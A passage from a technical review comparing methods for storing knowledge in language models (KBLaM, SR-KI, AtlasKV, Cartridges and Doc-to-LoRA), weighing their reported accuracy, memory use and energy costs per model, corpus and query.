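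That limit is suspiciously low, since 200 triples of 20 tokens each make only 4,000 tokens. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama on one H100 with a 120,000-token prompt. Wang and colleagues write that the memory for text grows with the square of its length, which is true if the software stores every attention score at once. Current serving programs don't, so KBLaM's memory advantage over them is much smaller.

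The researchers built a second store from the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. KBLaM did worse on these real-world facts than on the invented ones, but still better than the model with no store.

Compressing a fact into one key and one value also loses detail. The answers about Enron kept the meaning of the stored text but often changed the wording. Wang and colleagues warn that KBLaM may fail when a user needs an exact name or number, which rules out many uses in medicine, law or accounting.

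The KBLaM paper also tested whether the model would refuse to answer when the store lacked the fact. Of every 100 questions, 20 had no answer in the store. As the store grew, both KBLaM and the model with triples in its prompt wrongly refused more of the answerable questions, but KBLaM's wrong refusals increased more slowly. Neither became more likely to invent answers to the unanswerable ones.

Adding facts at only every third layer reduces the extra computation. The answers stayed about as good, but the model wrongly refused to answer more often. With facts at only every tenth layer, it stopped refusing altogether.

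### What happens as the store grows

More facts make it harder for attention to single out the right one. If there are M facts and all the wrong ones have the same score, the right one's score must be higher by ln(M − 1) for it to get half of the attention given to facts. That margin is 4.6 for 100 facts, the largest number used in training, and 9.2 for 10,000.

A large store can also draw so much attention that little is left for the question. KBLaM compensates by multiplying the facts' part of both sums by 100/M, which keeps their total weight roughly constant. This doesn't increase the right fact's weight relative to the other facts.

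*SR-KI* (Yu, Huang and Liu, 2025) tested KBLaM on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The model had to give both the fact and its letter label. With 100 triples, it gave the correct label for 97.3% of questions, but this fell to 78.2% with 1,000 triples and 0.9% with 10,000. Choosing letters at random would often do better than 0.9%, so the model had evidently stopped following the task. With 40,000 triples, it ran out of memory on a 40 GB GPU.

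This is far from the good performance that Wang and colleagues reported with 10,000 triples. One possible reason is that the 100/M correction may not have been used, since *SR-KI* doesn't mention it when describing the method. But the ranking of the facts was also poor. With 10,000 triples, the right facts were among the 100 with the most attention only 7% of the time.

Yu and colleagues improved the ranking of facts by training one layer directly to give the right ones more attention. The model kept only the top 100 facts and reused that selection in later layers. Label accuracy rose to 78.0% with 10,000 triples and was still 69.4% with 40,000. Both their system and KBLaM became worse at refusing unanswerable questions as the store grew, which contradicts the earlier finding.

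### AtlasKV and a billion triples

Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *AtlasKV*, make two criticisms of KBLaM: its training data is too uniform, and its memory use still grows too quickly. (AtlasKV is unrelated to Meta's Atlas.)

The first criticism is that KBLaM's invented triples cover only three properties, namely descriptions, purposes and objectives. A model trained only on these may not be able to answer questions about a cause or a rank. Huang and colleagues instead took 20,000 triples from a large knowledge graph and used GPT-4o-mini to turn each relation into a noun, so that "because" became "cause". The resulting questions covered many more properties.

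For the second problem, they arranged the keys in a tree with three levels. A store of a billion facts has 1,000 keys at the top, a million in the middle and a billion at the bottom. Each higher key is an average of a group of lower ones. For each token:

1. The model compares the token with the 1,000 top keys and keeps the best 128.
2. It compares the token with the 128,000 middle keys under those and keeps the best 64.
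3. It compares the token with the 64,000 facts under those and attends to the best 16.

That makes 193,000 comparisons instead of a billion. The number of comparisons is 193 times the cube root of the number of facts.

The table shows how often the right fact, out of 10,000 stored, received the most attention. The small encoder produces vectors of 384 numbers and the large one 3,072.

| Source of facts and encoder | KBLaM (%) | AtlasKV (%) | AtlasKV without the tree (%) |
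|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, small | 7–9 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Enron emails, large | 20.7 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
| Web pages, small | 3.6 | 40.0 | 61.8 |
| Web pages, large | 10.5 | 52.7 | 65.5 |

The tests were small. The scores with the small encoder are all multiples of 1/55, so there were probably only 55 questions. AtlasKV's lead on web pages is much too large to be chance, but those facts went through the same conversion as its training data. On the Enron emails with the large encoder, AtlasKV beat KBLaM only when it searched without the tree.

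Huang and colleagues may also have trained KBLaM less than the original study did. They describe batches of 10 examples, compared with 400 in the original. If they used batches of 10 for both systems, their longest KBLaM run with the small encoder used a fortieth as many examples as the original.

AtlasKV can handle a billion triples with less than 20 GB of GPU memory, but that test measured only memory. The accuracy comparison with KBLaM stops at 10,000 triples. The 20 GB figure excludes most of the store, which sits in the computer's ordinary memory or on disk. At two bytes per number, a billion pairs of vectors take up about 12 TB with the large encoder and 1.5 TB with the small one.

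Moving keys between the two kinds of memory takes time. With 10,000 triples, the average response took 6.21 seconds with the tree and 2.09 seconds without it. At this size, the tree saves GPU memory but probably increases energy use, because it could save energy only if the machine drew less than about a third as much power, which is unlikely.

### The energy for extracting triples

Both systems start from triples, which most organisations don't have. Wang and colleagues extracted triples from the Enron emails with a small language model fine-tuned for the task, then used a program to group duplicates.

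The earlier estimate for ChatRAG's documents was 6.2 kWh for about 502,000 chunks. At that rate, if each chunk gives five triples, extracting 10,000 triples takes 25 Wh, which is very little compared with training the adapters. Extracting a billion triples takes about 2,500 kWh, while encoding the 200 million chunks they come from for an ordinary vector index takes about 36 kWh.

AtlasKV then uses an average of 165.7 language model tokens per triple to rewrite the relations. With an 8-billion-parameter model, that would take another 2,200 kWh for a billion triples, six times the energy of pre-training BERT in Pittsburgh. Much of this seems avoidable, because the rewriting prompt contains only the relation and which end of the triple is missing. A program could save each result and reuse it whenever the same prompt recurs. When Huang and colleagues skipped the rewriting for the stored facts,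 in a test with 10,000 triples and no tree, accuracy on facts from scientific papers fell from 47.3% to 26.9%.

### Cartridges: a trained cache for each corpus

Eyuboglu and colleagues avoid triples by training a small set of key and value vectors, called a cartridge, to represent a whole corpus. A server can load the cartridge instead of the much larger cache that processing the text would produce.

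Training a cartridge to predict the corpus word for word didn't work well. It memorised the text almost perfectly but couldn't answer varied questions about it. The researchers therefore used a method they call self-study:

1. The language model reads a piece of the corpus, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and writes a question or request about it and a reply.
2. The same model, with the cartridge instead of the text, processes this conversation.
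3. Training adjusts the cartridge until the model's predictions match the ones it makes with the text in view. The model's own weights stay frozen.

On three long-text tests, cartridges matched the quality of putting the text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory on average. A GPU could also generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second, which would cut energy per token by 96% if its power draw stayed the same. That comparison assumes many users with different corpora, each needing a separate cache. If they all ask about the same corpus, the server can share one cache of the text, and the saving is smaller.

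Making a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter Llama takes about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or 4 GPU-hours. At the 600 W per GPU that Morrison and colleagues measured in training, this uses about 2.4 kWh. Processing a corpus of 100,000 tokens once takes about 3.5 Wh, so a cartridge saves energy after about 700 queries if the server would otherwise process the whole corpus for every query.

If the server would otherwise cache the text, a cartridge saves only part of the attention calculation. The break-even count then rises to about 190,000 queries for 300 tokens of question and answer. The true count is probably lower, because a large cache also limits how many requests the GPU can handle at once.

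### Doc-to-LoRA: an adapter from one reading

Even 30 minutes is too long when someone needs to ask about a document immediately. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to do the job in one pass. The frozen language model processes a document, and the hypernetwork turns the model's internal vectors into a LoRA adapter. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

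The hypernetwork has 309 million parameters. Training it for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model took about five days on eight H200 GPUs, or about 960 GPU-hours. At 600 W per GPU, that is about 576 kWh. Once trained, the hypernetwork makes an adapter for a document in less than a second. A developer has to repeat the training for every new language model.

On the short passages in SQuAD, the model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in the prompt, but on two tests with long documents it reached only about half. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained almost nothing from the adapters on long documents.

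The adapters can also worsen answers about other subjects. When the researchers made an adapter from a single unrelated sentence, the model's score on SQuAD questions fell from 0.201 to 0.096. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they stored a corpus in a LoRA adapter instead of a cartridge. Increasing the adapter's size lowered accuracy on MMLU from 54.7% to 45.3%, while larger cartridges lowered it only to 54.3%.

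Whether the hypernetwork's 576 kWh is worthwhile depends on the alternative. Training a separate adapter took more than 100 seconds per short passage, or about 17 Wh at 600 W, so the hypernetwork saves energy after about 35,000 documents. Not having to reread an 8,000-token document saves about 0.03 Wh per question, so recovering the 576 kWh that way takes some 20 million queries.

### When each system uses its energy

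| System | Once per language model | For each corpus | For each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached text | nothing | one reading, then storage | attention to every stored token |
| KBLaM | 24–48 GPU-hours | extracting and encoding triples | attention to every fact |
| AtlasKV | adapter training on 20,000 triples | extracting, rewriting, encoding and grouping triples | a three-level search, with transfers between memories |
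| Cartridges | nothing | about 4 GPU-hours | attention to a small trained cache |
| Doc-to-LoRA | about 960 GPU-hours | under a second per document | small extra multiplications in each layer |

The preparation for each corpus matters most when facts change. With KBLaM, a developer encodes the changed triple again, which takes almost no energy. With Doc-to-LoRA, the model reads the changed document once more. A cartridge needs another self-study run, because its vectors don't correspond to particular facts. If the corpus changes every week, a cartridge has to be used for about 100 queries a day to use less energy than reading the text afresh for each query, or about 27,000 a day to use less than a cached copy.
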